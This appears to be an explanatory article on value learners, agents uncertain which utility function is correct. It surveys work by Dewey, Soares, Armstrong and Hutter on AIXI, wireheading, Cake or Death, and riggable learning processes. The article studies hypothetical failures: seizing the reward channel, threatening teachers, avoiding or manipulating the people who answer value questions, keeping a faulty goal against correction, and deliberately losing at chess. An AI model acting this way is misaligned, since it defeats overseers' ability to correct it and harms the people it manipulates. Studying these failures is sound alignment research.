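# Bayesian agents that are uncertain which utility function is correct

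## Why an agent might be given uncertainty about its goal

A value learner is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that is uncertain about its goal. It has a set of candidate goals, each a function that scores outcomes, and it assigns each candidate a probability. It revises these probabilities as it acts and observes, and at every step it takes the action that scores best on average across the candidates. Researchers in artificial intelligence theory proposed the model because the two obvious ways of giving a machine a goal, rewarding it for good behaviour and writing the goal down, both seem to fail once the machine is capable enough.

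### Agents, utilities and probabilities

An agent performs an action, its environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that brings somebody a sandwich and can fly to either their workplace or their home. Turning left is an action, and the camera image that follows is an observation. The *interaction history*, written h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far, for instance "took off, saw the high street, turned left, saw a car park".

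A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome or complete history, with higher numbers for better ones. A simple one for the drone assigns 1 if the person gets the sandwich and 0 if not. The result of an action is rarely certain, so the agent compares actions by *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the drone thinks the probability that the person is at home is 0.7, flying there has an expected utility of 0.7 and flying to the workplace has 0.3.

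The agent uses *Bayes' rule* to update its probabilities after an observation. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis had beforehand (the prior) by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), then rescales the products so that they add up to one (the posterior). Suppose the drone sees the person's car at their workplace, which has a probability of 0.9 if the person is at work and 0.1 if they are at home. The products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for work and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for home. After rescaling, the probability of work is about 0.79, so the drone should now land at the office.

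A value learner applies the same arithmetic to utility functions rather than to a plain fact such as where somebody is. Suppose the drone's owner might care mostly about speed or mostly about not waking a baby with the rotors. One candidate utility function counts minutes and the other counts decibels. Each has a prior probability, P(U), before any evidence and a posterior, P(U|h), after the history h. Everyone understands how a car in a car park bears on where its driver is, but a complaint from the owner bears on P(U|h) only if somebody has supplied a rule for how probable that complaint would be under each candidate.

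### An ideal agent that maximizes reward

The proposal to make an agent uncertain about its utility function grew out of an older theory in which the agent is uncertain about nearly everything else. That theory centers on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the definition in a single line. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It rules out programs that contradict the history and gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones, with a 10-bit program starting at about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit program. The environment sends a numerical reward with each observation, and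 AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Because AIXI is incomputable, it falls outside the class of environments it considers and cannot represent itself as part of the world. Programmers have built approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

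AIXI's goal of maximizing reward is fixed, even though AIXI starts out not knowing what earns reward. It has to learn which actions increase its reward, but not whether reward is the right thing to maximize.

### What goes wrong with reward

In *Learning What to Value*, the paper that introduced value learners, Dewey (2011) argues that reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that people do not share this goal. A teacher who rewards an agent for doing something useful is hoping that the reward will continue to depend on usefulness.

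An agent built to maximize a reward signal has reason to do the work its teacher intends for as long as the teacher controls the signal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per cycle, the intended work earns 0.8, and the agent has 1,000 cycles left. Working to the end earns 800. If the agent can instead spend 50 cycles without reward taking over the device that sends the signal, and then hold the signal at 1, it earns 950. An agent defined only to maximize total reward would choose the takeover, which is usually called wireheading. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind behaves as intended only until it can gain decisive control of its reward channel.

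Hutter was less worried, at least about the crude version. In a list of brief guesses about a robot controlled by AIXI, he thinks it would probably not hack its own reward system, because a robot that did so would soon stop working and earn little reward. But that reply covers only an agent that neglects its power supply. An agent that secures both its power supply and its reward device loses nothing by taking over its reward, and Hutter also guesses that the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, suggest that such an agent may never become superintelligent, since it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. If they are right, the agent is less dangerous, but there is also less reason to build it.

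Their preferred alternative is a utility function that values states of affairs in the world, and Soares uses a story to show why the distinction matters. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saves to make the operator's life nicer, and report that all is well. The second course may score higher if it is judged by what the operator observes, but hardly anyone who knew what had happened would prefer it. So somebody has to write a goal that refers to the friend.

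### What goes wrong with writing the goal down

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must therefore find a utility function that captures it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had attempted this in 2001. He suggested training a simple system to recognize positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to bring about as many of those recognized emotions as possible. Soares argues that the second system would make a great many cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness, because they trigger the recognizer as well as happy people do. Hibbard accepted in 2012 that his proposal had this flaw.

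Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the general principle that a system that optimizes a function of only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something that people care about. Hibbard's goal counts the human-shaped objects that seem happy, but leaves out their average size and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, these objects are about two metres tall and are people, so the count looks like a good measure. But the count is highest when the objects are tiny, and the smallest things that can show the outward signs of emotion have little moral worth.

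Patches to the goal are a natural response, but they close only the routes to a high count that the designers have thought of, and the machine still maximizes the count. If the designers require real humans, the machine drugs those humans. If they also forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of the humans' brains directly. Soares cites a physical experiment from 2002 in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a genetic algorithm (a search procedure modelled on natural selection) to develop an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with every feature the researchers considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

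The circuit shows that a search can exploit a feature its designers left out, but it is a single case with a weak optimizer. Soares supports the claim that optima tend to lie at extremes with a theorem about linear programming, and says only that something intuitively similar holds for goals in general. His conclusion that hand specification is "difficult if not impossible" also rests on a thesis he assumes without defending, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that human values have many components and that getting one of them wrong can destroy most of the value. Soares mentions a possible solution that doesn't involve learning, a system that optimizes less hard, but does not pursue it. The argument seems to give good reason not to rely on hand-written utility functions for a very powerful agent, but it does not establish that learning the function is the only remedy.

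Soares argues that an intelligent machine might work out what its makers meant and still not act on it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasant for the sake of reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Designers therefore have to build the machine to act on what they intended.

### From Dewey to Soares

Proposals for getting human values into a machine predate value learning. In *Value Learning*, a LessWrong wiki article last updated in 2024, joaolkf and RogerDearnaley date most of the early proposals, including "coherent extrapolated volition", to between 2004 and 2010, and credit Dewey with value learning. Dewey presented it at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. He was motivated by the statistician I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves, after which the fate of human values would depend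 on the machines' goals. Dewey keeps the general shape of AIXI but replaces the reward with a pool of utility functions, each with a probability given the history. His formula averages over both the possible futures and the pool. He claims that the resulting agent can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, on the important condition that its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function.

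Bostrom's book brought the idea to a much wider readership three years later. He illustrates it with a sealed envelope containing a written description of some values. The agent's final goal is to realize whatever the description says. It cannot look inside, but it can gather evidence about what the writer probably wrote. As a value learner like this gathers evidence, its estimate of the contents changes, but its goal, "do what is in the envelope", stays the same.

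Soares's paper followed in January 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published it as the last of six reports setting out its research agenda, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), and a workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version in 2016. Soares notes that programmers can train a system to recognize cats in videos, though nobody can write a formal criterion for doing so by hand, and perhaps they can train one to recognize good outcomes too. His learner rates outcomes on the basis of labelled examples and need not have Dewey's explicit probabilities. He acknowledges that it could still end up valuing animatronic figures. If the training set rates happy people high and suffering people low, and includes no fake people, it fits the hypothesis that anything human-shaped and cheerful is valuable. He would therefore have the system ask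 its operators about whatever the examples leave open. With this approach, people don't have to list everything that matters, but they still have to supply evidence that covers it, which may be easier.

### Three meanings of "correct"

A value learner assigns each candidate utility function a probability of being correct, and writers have used "correct" in at least three senses.

For Soares, the standard is what the designers or operators intend, which is natural for an engineer but hard to make precise. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that there is no satisfactory definition of human values for such an agent to aim at, and that the standard concept of preference is not an adequate definition. He proposes defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Soares adds that operators may not know what they intend, especially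 when the instruction amounts to "do what I would want if I had more knowledge and more time to think". The *intended utility function* is the one the designers would want the agent to maximize, and the agent's set of candidates may not include it.

A moral realist, who holds that some values are true regardless of what anyone wants, could read "correct" as "morally true". On that reading, the designers might be mistaken, in which case an agent that learned well would end up disagreeing with them.

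In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) writes C(u) for the statement that the utility function u is correct, and P(C(u)|w) for its probability in a possible world w. He rejects the realist reading of C(u). An agent could have any motivation and ignore the true morality even if there were one, so he wants notation that describes the agent and makes no claim about ethics. He uses "moral fact" to mean any fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its values. P(C(u)|w) may stay strictly between 0 and 1 even in a world that the agent knows completely, because the programming can leave open whether u is correct.

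Armstrong's usage of "correct" is the right one for following the mathematics, but it doesn't imply that the correct utility function is a good one. Suppose programmers write the rule that the correct utility function is the one named in the latest message from their office account, and an intruder gets the password. The function that the intruder names is then correct by definition, and an agent that maximizes it has made no error of inference. Armstrong's paper deals with how an agent can change its values without manipulating the change. He calls getting the agent to converge on human-friendly values the other, "much bigger" part of the problem.

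A value learner's success depends on how closely the utility function its update rule specifies matches the one its designers intended. Four questions bear on this. What should count as evidence about a utility function, when observations don't come labeled with their moral meaning? Which evidence will the agent gather, given that it chooses its own actions and may sometimes do better by not asking? Will the posterior settle on the intended utility function or on another that fits the same data? And what will the agent do while it is still unsure, when some of its possible actions are irreversible?

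## How the agent weighs candidate utility functions and picks an action

Each of those four questions concerns some part of a single formula, which Dewey reached by changing one term in a simpler one.

### From one utility function to a pool of candidates

Let h be the interaction history so far, a an action that the agent could take next, and H a complete history, which starts with h and a and runs to the end of the agent's life. Dewey's simpler agent has one fixed utility function U. It takes the action a with the highest value of

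Σ_H P(H | h, a) · U(H)

where Σ_H is a sum over all complete histories. The value learner takes the action with the highest value of

Σ_H P(H | h, a) · Σ_U P(U | H) · U(H)

where Σ_U is a sum over the candidate utility functions. Both formulas come from *Learning What to Value*, in slightly heavier notation.

The first term, P(H | h, a), is the probability the agent assigns to each complete history if it does a now. A complete history includes the agent's own later actions as well as its observations, so the agent has to predict its own behaviour too. Dewey has it do this by induction, as it would predict anything else, because something in its surroundings might damage or alter the machine before it acts again. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring keep AIXI's method instead, in a paper from the same conference proceedings (*Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks,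 2011). Their agents assume that they will take the best available action at every later step, and work backwards from there. The two methods should agree for an agent that correctly expects to keep maximizing the same thing.

U(H) is the score that a candidate utility function gives to a complete history H. A history contains only actions and observations, but people mostly care about what happened in the world, so a good U averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given H. Suppose the drone's last camera image shows its owner holding a sandwich, and such images are right 95% of the time. A candidate that assigns 1 to a delivered sandwich and 0 to any other outcome then gives this history 0.95. If the drone had earlier taped a photograph of its owner holding a sandwich over its lens, the history would include the taping, and a well-designed U would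 give the image little weight. Dewey therefore argues that an agent with a properly designed U gains nothing by tampering with its sensors. He also argues that the agent has no reason to swap U for something easier to satisfy, because it would use its current U to score the future in which the swap happens.

The value learner's extra term is P(U | H), the posterior probability of a candidate at the end of a complete history, so the agent judges each possible future by the evidence it would have in that future. For example, the drone is unsure whether its owner cares about speed or quiet, and each candidate scores flights out of 10. A fast, loud flight gets 10 for speed and 2 for quiet, and a slow one gets 3 and 8. If the owner never says anything, both candidates stay at 0.5, so the fast flight is worth 6 and the slow one 5.5. A message from the owner about the baby can reverse this ranking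 without changing any of the scores. If the message comes before the flight and raises the probability of "quiet" to 0.8, the fast flight is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and the slow one 7.

### The effective utility function

A two-line proof shows that a value learner has a utility function from the start, so it is not a new kind of agent in that respect.

1. Define Ū(H) = Σ_U P(U | H) · U(H). The right-hand side depends only on H, so Ū assigns exactly one number to each complete history.
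2. Put Ū(H) in place of the inner sum in the value learner's formula. The result is Σ_H P(H | h, a) · Ū(H), which is the formula for an agent with the single fixed utility function Ū.

Ū is the agent's *effective utility function*. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, construct the same function for agents that learn a reward function while they act on it. (Their reward functions also score complete histories, so they play the part of candidates here.)

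A value learner is an expected-utility maximizer, so whatever is true of all such maximizers is true of it. Dewey's argument about self-modification therefore applies. A value learner uses its current learning rule to evaluate any rewrite of that rule, and will usually rate the rewrite poorly. This is desirable if the rule is right. But if the designers made a mistake in P(U | H), the agent will usually try to keep the faulty rule, just as an agent with an ordinary fixed goal would try to keep its goal.

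However, proving that Ū exists rules out almost no behavior. Armstrong points out that one can model any decision-making agent as maximizing some utility function, though perhaps a very complicated one. The value learner differs from other agents in the shape of Ū, which gives the same fast flight 6 in one history and 3.6 in another because of a text message. Hardly anybody would think of writing down such a function directly, and it would be enormous. A pool of candidates and a rule for weighing them specify it compactly, and the agent doesn't need to store the candidates one by one if it can calculate or estimate their weighted sum.

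One also cannot infer the learning process from Ū. An agent that always assigns probability ½ to each of U₁ and U₂ has the same effective utility function as an agent that is certain of ½U₁ + ½U₂, so the two behave identically. Armstrong and colleagues add that one cannot tell from Ū whether the agent can manipulate what it learns. They therefore evaluate learning processes rather than the resulting utility functions.

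Dewey's agent lives for a fixed number of cycles. For an agent that may live forever, somebody has to prove that a best policy exists, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do so for a version of AIXI with any continuous utility function over histories. "Continuous" means roughly that events far enough in the future hardly change the total. If an agent instead earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it does better by waiting one more step, however long it has already waited, and no policy is best. They do not treat uncertainty about utility, but their theorem covers an effective utility function that is continuous, which requires very late evidence about the candidates to matter as little as very late events. (Utilities with no upper limit raise further problems.)

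### When there is nothing left to learn

Suppose that no further observation can change the agent's probabilities for the candidates. P(U | H) then equals P(U | h) in every future that is still possible, and the effective utility function becomes

Σ_U P(U | h) · U(H)

The weights no longer depend on how the future goes, so the weighted sum is the mean of the candidate utility functions under their current probabilities. The agent would make the same decisions if it replaced the distribution with this mean.

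The mean can favour an action that no candidate ranks first. Suppose the drone's radio has failed, it gives speed and quiet equal probability, and it has three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 7 on both. The means are 5, 5 and 7, so the drone takes the third route, which an agent certain of either candidate would reject. If the third route scored 4 on both, the drone would instead take one of the other two, even though each scores 0 under one candidate. The result also depends on the scales. An engineer who measured speed in seconds rather than minutes could multiply the speed candidate's numbers by 60, and the quiet candidate would then have almost no effect on the choice.

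Under this reduction, an agent that is 50% sure of each of two goals, and can learn nothing more, is no more cautious or willing to listen than an agent built with the average goal. Uncertainty about utility changes behaviour only when the agent might still receive evidence and could still act on it. In the simplest case, it can get that evidence by asking a question.

### Cake or Death

*Cake, or death!*, a forum post on value learning, describes an agent that does not know whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. Armstrong works through the same example in his paper. One candidate utility function counts cakes and the other counts deaths, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which utility function is correct, without losing any utility, and it will take the answer as final.

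If the agent doesn't ask, it has to act on the mean of the candidate utility functions. A cake has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths have 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent kills three people.

If the agent asks, it expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and knows that it will do as it is told. The expected utility of asking depends on which probabilities the agent uses to score the later act. Suppose it uses its current probabilities. If the answer is "cake", it bakes one cake, which it values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so the agent does not ask.

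Now suppose the agent scores each future by the posterior it would hold in that future. If it hears "cake", it will be certain that cakes count, and the cake will be worth 1. If it hears "death", the three deaths will be worth 3. The average is 2, so it asks.

The table adds an agent that keeps its weights at 0.5 permanently and ignores any answer.

| What the agent does with the answer | How it scores the later act | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
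|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys it | By its present probabilities | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ignores it | By its present probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Obeys it | By the posterior in each future | 2 | 1.5 |

The agent that ignores answers is consistent and merely indifferent to the question. A problem arises when an agent expects to change its mind but uses its present values to judge what its future self will do, much as a committed smoker might avoid a doctor who could persuade him to quit. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem.

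In this example the naive agent loses by asking, and it can never gain from a question that is purely about values. Without an answer, it takes the act that ranks highest under its current mean utility function. An answer either leaves that choice unchanged or moves the agent to an act that ranks no higher under the same function. The agent therefore has reason to resist anything that would change its values.

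Asking raises the correctly scored agent's expected utility by 0.5. The whole gain comes from the case in which cakes are what matter, which has a probability of one half. In that case, asking leads the agent to make one cake, worth 1, instead of causing three deaths, worth 0. If deaths are what matter, the agent causes three deaths whether it asks or not. It would give up at most 0.5 in expected utility for an answer, so it might never ask a programmer who was slow or expensive to reach.

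The mistake is a small change in the formula. Armstrong's weight for a utility function, P(C(u) | w), depends on the possible world w. The naive version replaces this with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability given the evidence so far and the action under consideration. An agent that has just decided to ask still considers both answers equally likely, so this probability is 0.5 both in the world where the programmer says "cake" and in the world where the programmer says "death". This ignores what the agent will have learned from the answer. Armstrong says the error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make elsewhere without noticing. Dewey's formula avoids it because P(U | H) depends on the complete history, which includes the answer.

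Even with correct scoring, an agent may not ask, and a version of the problem can still arise when the agent can foresee the answer. Whether it does depends on where P(U | H) comes from.

### Stipulating the posterior or deriving it

Designers can stipulate P(U | H) by writing a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidates for every complete history. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process this way and illustrate it with a child who is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor, and can ask either their mother or their father. Whichever parent the child asks, the banker utility function gets probability 1 if the answer is "banker", and the doctor utility function does if the answer is "doctor".

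The alternative is to derive the posterior from a joint prior over environments and utility functions. An environment, written μ, is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. It specifies what the mother would say if the child asked her, even if the child never does. The designers supply a prior P(μ) over environments and, for each environment, the probability P(U | μ) that a given candidate is correct in it. The agent uses Bayes' rule to learn which environment it is in, and its opinion about utility follows:

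P(U | h) = Σ_μ P(U | μ) · P(μ | h)

The child's four-line rule can be derived in some cases, such as when the parents are certain to agree and are equally likely to favour either career. There are then two possible environments, and the designers can declare the banker function correct in one and the doctor function correct in the other. Asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in, which gives the same four lines.

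Suppose instead that each parent's opinion is an independent coin toss, which gives four equally likely environments. In one of them, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of the banker function. This environment is still possible after that answer, so the banker function must have probability 1 in it. Likewise, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of the doctor function, so the doctor function must also have probability 1 in this environment. The two functions can't both have probability 1, so no joint prior with these four environments produces the rule, even though each line of the rule is a valid probability distribution.

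To fix this, the designers have to decide what the parents' answers are evidence of. They might define the correct function as the one the mother would name. Asking her then reveals the correct function, and the father's answer matters only as evidence of hers. If the parents agree 80% of the time and both careers are equally likely beforehand, hearing "banker" from the father raises the probability of the banker function from 0.5 to 0.8. If their opinions are independent, the probability stays at 0.5.

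A derived posterior allows the agent to do the value learner's sum in another order:

Σ_U P(U | h) · Σ_H P(H | h, a, U) · U(H)

The agent supposes each candidate is correct in turn, forecasts what would then happen after action a, and scores the result by that candidate. It then averages the scores, weighting each by the candidate's present probability. In Cake or Death, if cakes are what matter, the programmer will say so and the agent will make one cake, worth 1. If deaths are what matter, it will cause three, worth 3. With present probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 2, as before. Using present probabilities causes no error here because the forecast changes with the candidate. The naive agent uses the same probabilities, but its forecast ignores which candidate is correct.

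Dewey believed that his agent could not deliberately raise or lower the probability of any candidate utility function if its probabilities obeyed the usual axioms. This holds for a posterior derived from a joint prior, but the axioms alone do not guarantee it. They allow the banker function to have probability 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if the child asks the father. The stipulated rule implies exactly these probabilities when the child already knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine. Ruling this out requires a further condition, that the agent's choice of action does not itself change the probability that any candidate is correct.

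Armstrong makes the related complaint that Dewey fails to distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent, which can change the expected utility. Suppose a restaurant hands the drone a sealed parcel containing whichever meal the owner ordered, beef or tofu, and the owner wants what they ordered. The drone doesn't know which it is. The owner gets the right meal in every possible world, so an agent that scores each world separately, as in Armstrong's formula, gives the delivery 1. Dewey's formula averages over what the owner might want and what the parcel might contain separately. The "wants beef" candidate has probability 0.5 and assigns the history a utility of 0.5, because the parcel may hold tofu. The tofu candidate does the same, so the total is 0.5, even though the owner is certain to get the right meal. Calculating each U(H) on the assumption that U is the correct function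 fixes this by restoring the link between what the owner wants and what is in the parcel.

Deriving the posterior takes more work because the designers have to specify which candidate is correct in every environment the agent considers possible, including those where nobody ever asks a question. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this means settling a great deal in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent" for a rule about asking a parent. A joint prior makes the agent's updates consistent with one another, but a badly chosen P(U | μ) can still make the wrong function correct by definition, as the rule about the office account did once an intruder had the password.

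## When an agent can influence what it learns about its own goal

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey claims that a value learner cannot purposely make any candidate utility function more or less probable. This holds only if the agent's actions don't affect which candidate is correct. Pointing a telescope at the stars doesn't change them, but an agent that asks people what to value may well affect which candidate is correct, because it chooses whom to ask, when and how, and these choices can change the answer.

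### The premise behind Dewey's claim

Suppose the agent takes action a and then sees an observation o. Its posterior for a candidate U, averaged over the observations it might see, is

Σ_o P(o | a) · P(U | a, o) = P(U | a)

This follows from the axioms. If the agent now gives U a probability of 0.5 and expects the answer to change that to 0.9 or 0.1, it must consider the two answers equally likely. Armstrong calls this rule *conservation of expected evidence* and compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which an agent that knows its future probabilities should adopt them now.

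But the equation doesn't compare a with any other action. To compare actions, Dewey's claim needs P(U | a) to equal P(U) for every action a. This holds if the correct utility function depends on something already fixed, such as what the drone's owner ordered yesterday. It can fail if the correct function depends on what the owner will say tomorrow, since the drone may affect what the owner says.

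*Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, illustrates the failure with a coin. Somebody tosses the coin and leaves it on a rock. In an hour, an agent may visit it for a few minutes, and the agent wants to know which side will be up an hour after that. It starts with a probability of one half for each side and updates on the last thing it sees, as in ordinary learning, but it is also allowed to turn the coin over during its visit. If it turns the coin to heads and leaves, it is right to be certain of heads. If one utility function is correct when the coin shows heads and another when it shows tails, the agent can choose its own goal by turning the coin, without any of its probabilities being mistaken.

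### Refusing to ask because the answer is predictable

In the basic Cake or Death problem, if the agent scores each future by the posterior it would hold in that future, it asks its programmer which utility function is correct. In Armstrong's variant, the agent still gives each utility function a probability of 0.5 and can still make one cake or cause three deaths, but it has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would answer "cake".

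If the agent asks, it will become certain that cakes count and make one, for an expected utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The agent has scored both futures correctly, but its learning rule is faulty. The rule counts the programmer's answer only once the programmer has given it, even if the agent already knows what the answer would be. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

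If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, asking would have an expected utility of 3 and not asking 1.5. The agent would then sacrifice up to 1.5 in expected utility to hear "cake". Armstrong warns that such a sacrifice could be very painful for people.

The agent may also be able to choose who answers. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, another forum post, the world contains 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", and one called Gertrude, who would say "death". If the agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, asking a Harry is worth 1 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent seeks out Gertrude. The number of Harrys doesn't affect this calculation.

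Armstrong lists subtler methods for an agent that can predict its respondents well. It could wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto somebody and to pushing somebody in front of the train, although the cases are formally similar, so an agent that generalizes from simple examples could pose whichever version gets the answer it needs. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

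*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for this kind of fault by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's job is only to flag pictures of the digit 9.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy is to impose the missing premise as a condition on the agent's values. For every utility function u and every action a,

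E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

where C(u) again means that u is correct, and E is the average over what the agent might observe after a. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It allows the agent to learn a great deal. A question may move the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, so long as the agent considers the two equally likely. It may not move the probability in a direction the agent can predict.

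The agent that foresees "cake" breaks the condition, because asking would be certain to raise the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 1. To satisfy the condition, the agent must already give that function probability 1. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* explains that an agent that knows a human would answer "cake" knows it should value cake without having to ask. It makes the cake whether or not it asks, and has no reason to avoid the programmer.

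Armstrong shows that this condition is still too weak. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the one that is hard to make. The agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one, and it will find out which is which before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable informant tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will make one of the hard one, certain that this is right, for a value of 1. The agent therefore avoids the informant. Yet the condition holds, because the informant's statement alone would leave each utility function with a probability of 0.5.

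The statement does change what the agent would conclude from a further fact. Before hearing it, the agent gives the cake function a probability of 0.5 if cakes turn out to be easy. Afterwards, it gives that function a probability of 0 in the same case. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact f:

E[P(C(u) | f, a)] = P(C(u) | f)

If the agent knows that, after hearing the informant, it would reject the cake function on finding that cakes are easy to make, then it must be ready to reject the function on that finding before hearing the informant. It will make the hard thing whether or not it listens, so it loses nothing by listening.

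Requiring this for *every* fact is a strong demand. If f is a complete description of the environment, including how each person would answer each question, the condition means that, given f, no action changes the probability that any candidate is correct. Designers specify such probabilities when they write down P(U | μ), the probability of each candidate U in each environment μ.

Armstrong concludes that an agent that meets the stronger condition and scores futures correctly never avoids free information about values, facts or mixtures of the two. But it doesn't want to learn its values as an end in itself, and it would be indifferent to learning them if it couldn't affect the world. He suggests that designers may want to add a preference for learning, at least early on, but this would give the agent a reason to avoid anyone likely to make it less sure of its values. He also says it isn't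 clear how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and that designers may have to restrict the facts the condition covers.

### Three kinds of learning process

Armstrong and colleagues define these ideas as properties of a learning process, the rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate utility functions. Whether a rule is safe may depend on the agent's prior over environments.

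A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if designers could derive it from a joint prior over environments and utility functions. This means that some choice of P(U | μ), the probability that utility function U is correct in environment μ, yields the process's probabilities after every complete history H. The agent can learn which environment it is in, but it can't change which utility function is correct there.

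The weaker property concerns averages. At the end of a complete history, the agent has a mean utility function, e(H) = Σ_U P(U | H) · U. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history h, the average

Σ_H P(H | h, π) · e(H)

is the same for every policy. If the average depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging P(μ | H) over the complete histories a policy might produce always gives back P(μ | h), whatever the policy.

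The child in the paper's example must choose between banking and medicine and accepts either parent's answer as final. The child can have any of the three kinds of process, depending only on the prior, because the child's rule stays the same. In the example, it is easier to do well by the banker function, so it gives 10 whatever happens, and the doctor function gives 1.

| What the child believes | Asking the mother gives | Asking the father gives | Learning process |
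|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't favour a career by choosing which parent to ask, but in the worlds where they disagree, that choice still decides which utility function it ends up with. If the child knows what each parent will say, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother, because that leads to a utility of 10 rather than 1.

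### A chess player that tries to lose

An agent can still abuse a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. On heads, the agent plays white, and the learning process selects a utility function that gives 1 if white wins. On tails, the agent plays black, and the process selects the opposite function. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two utility functions without swapping the sides.

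Each function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because it then plays one color while wanting the other to win, and it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. The designers wanted the agent to try to win. Armstrong's condition that covers every fact would rule out the swap, because it changes the probability of the "white wins" function from 1 to 0 given that the coin lands heads.

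A partial converse still holds. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same mean utility function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies. The proof works because an environment is defined by how it responds to every possible series of actions, so there are usually far more environments than complete histories. Each environment can have its own utility function, which leaves enough freedom to make the averages match those of the unriggable process.

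In the example of the child with independent parents, suppose the correct function is twice the banker function if both parents would say "banker", twice the doctor function if both would say "doctor", and zero if they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child doesn't know whether the father would agree, so it averages twice the banker function with zero and gets the banker function, as its rule requires. The same holds for the father's answers. The child therefore behaves exactly like someone who thinks their career matters only if their parents would agree about it.

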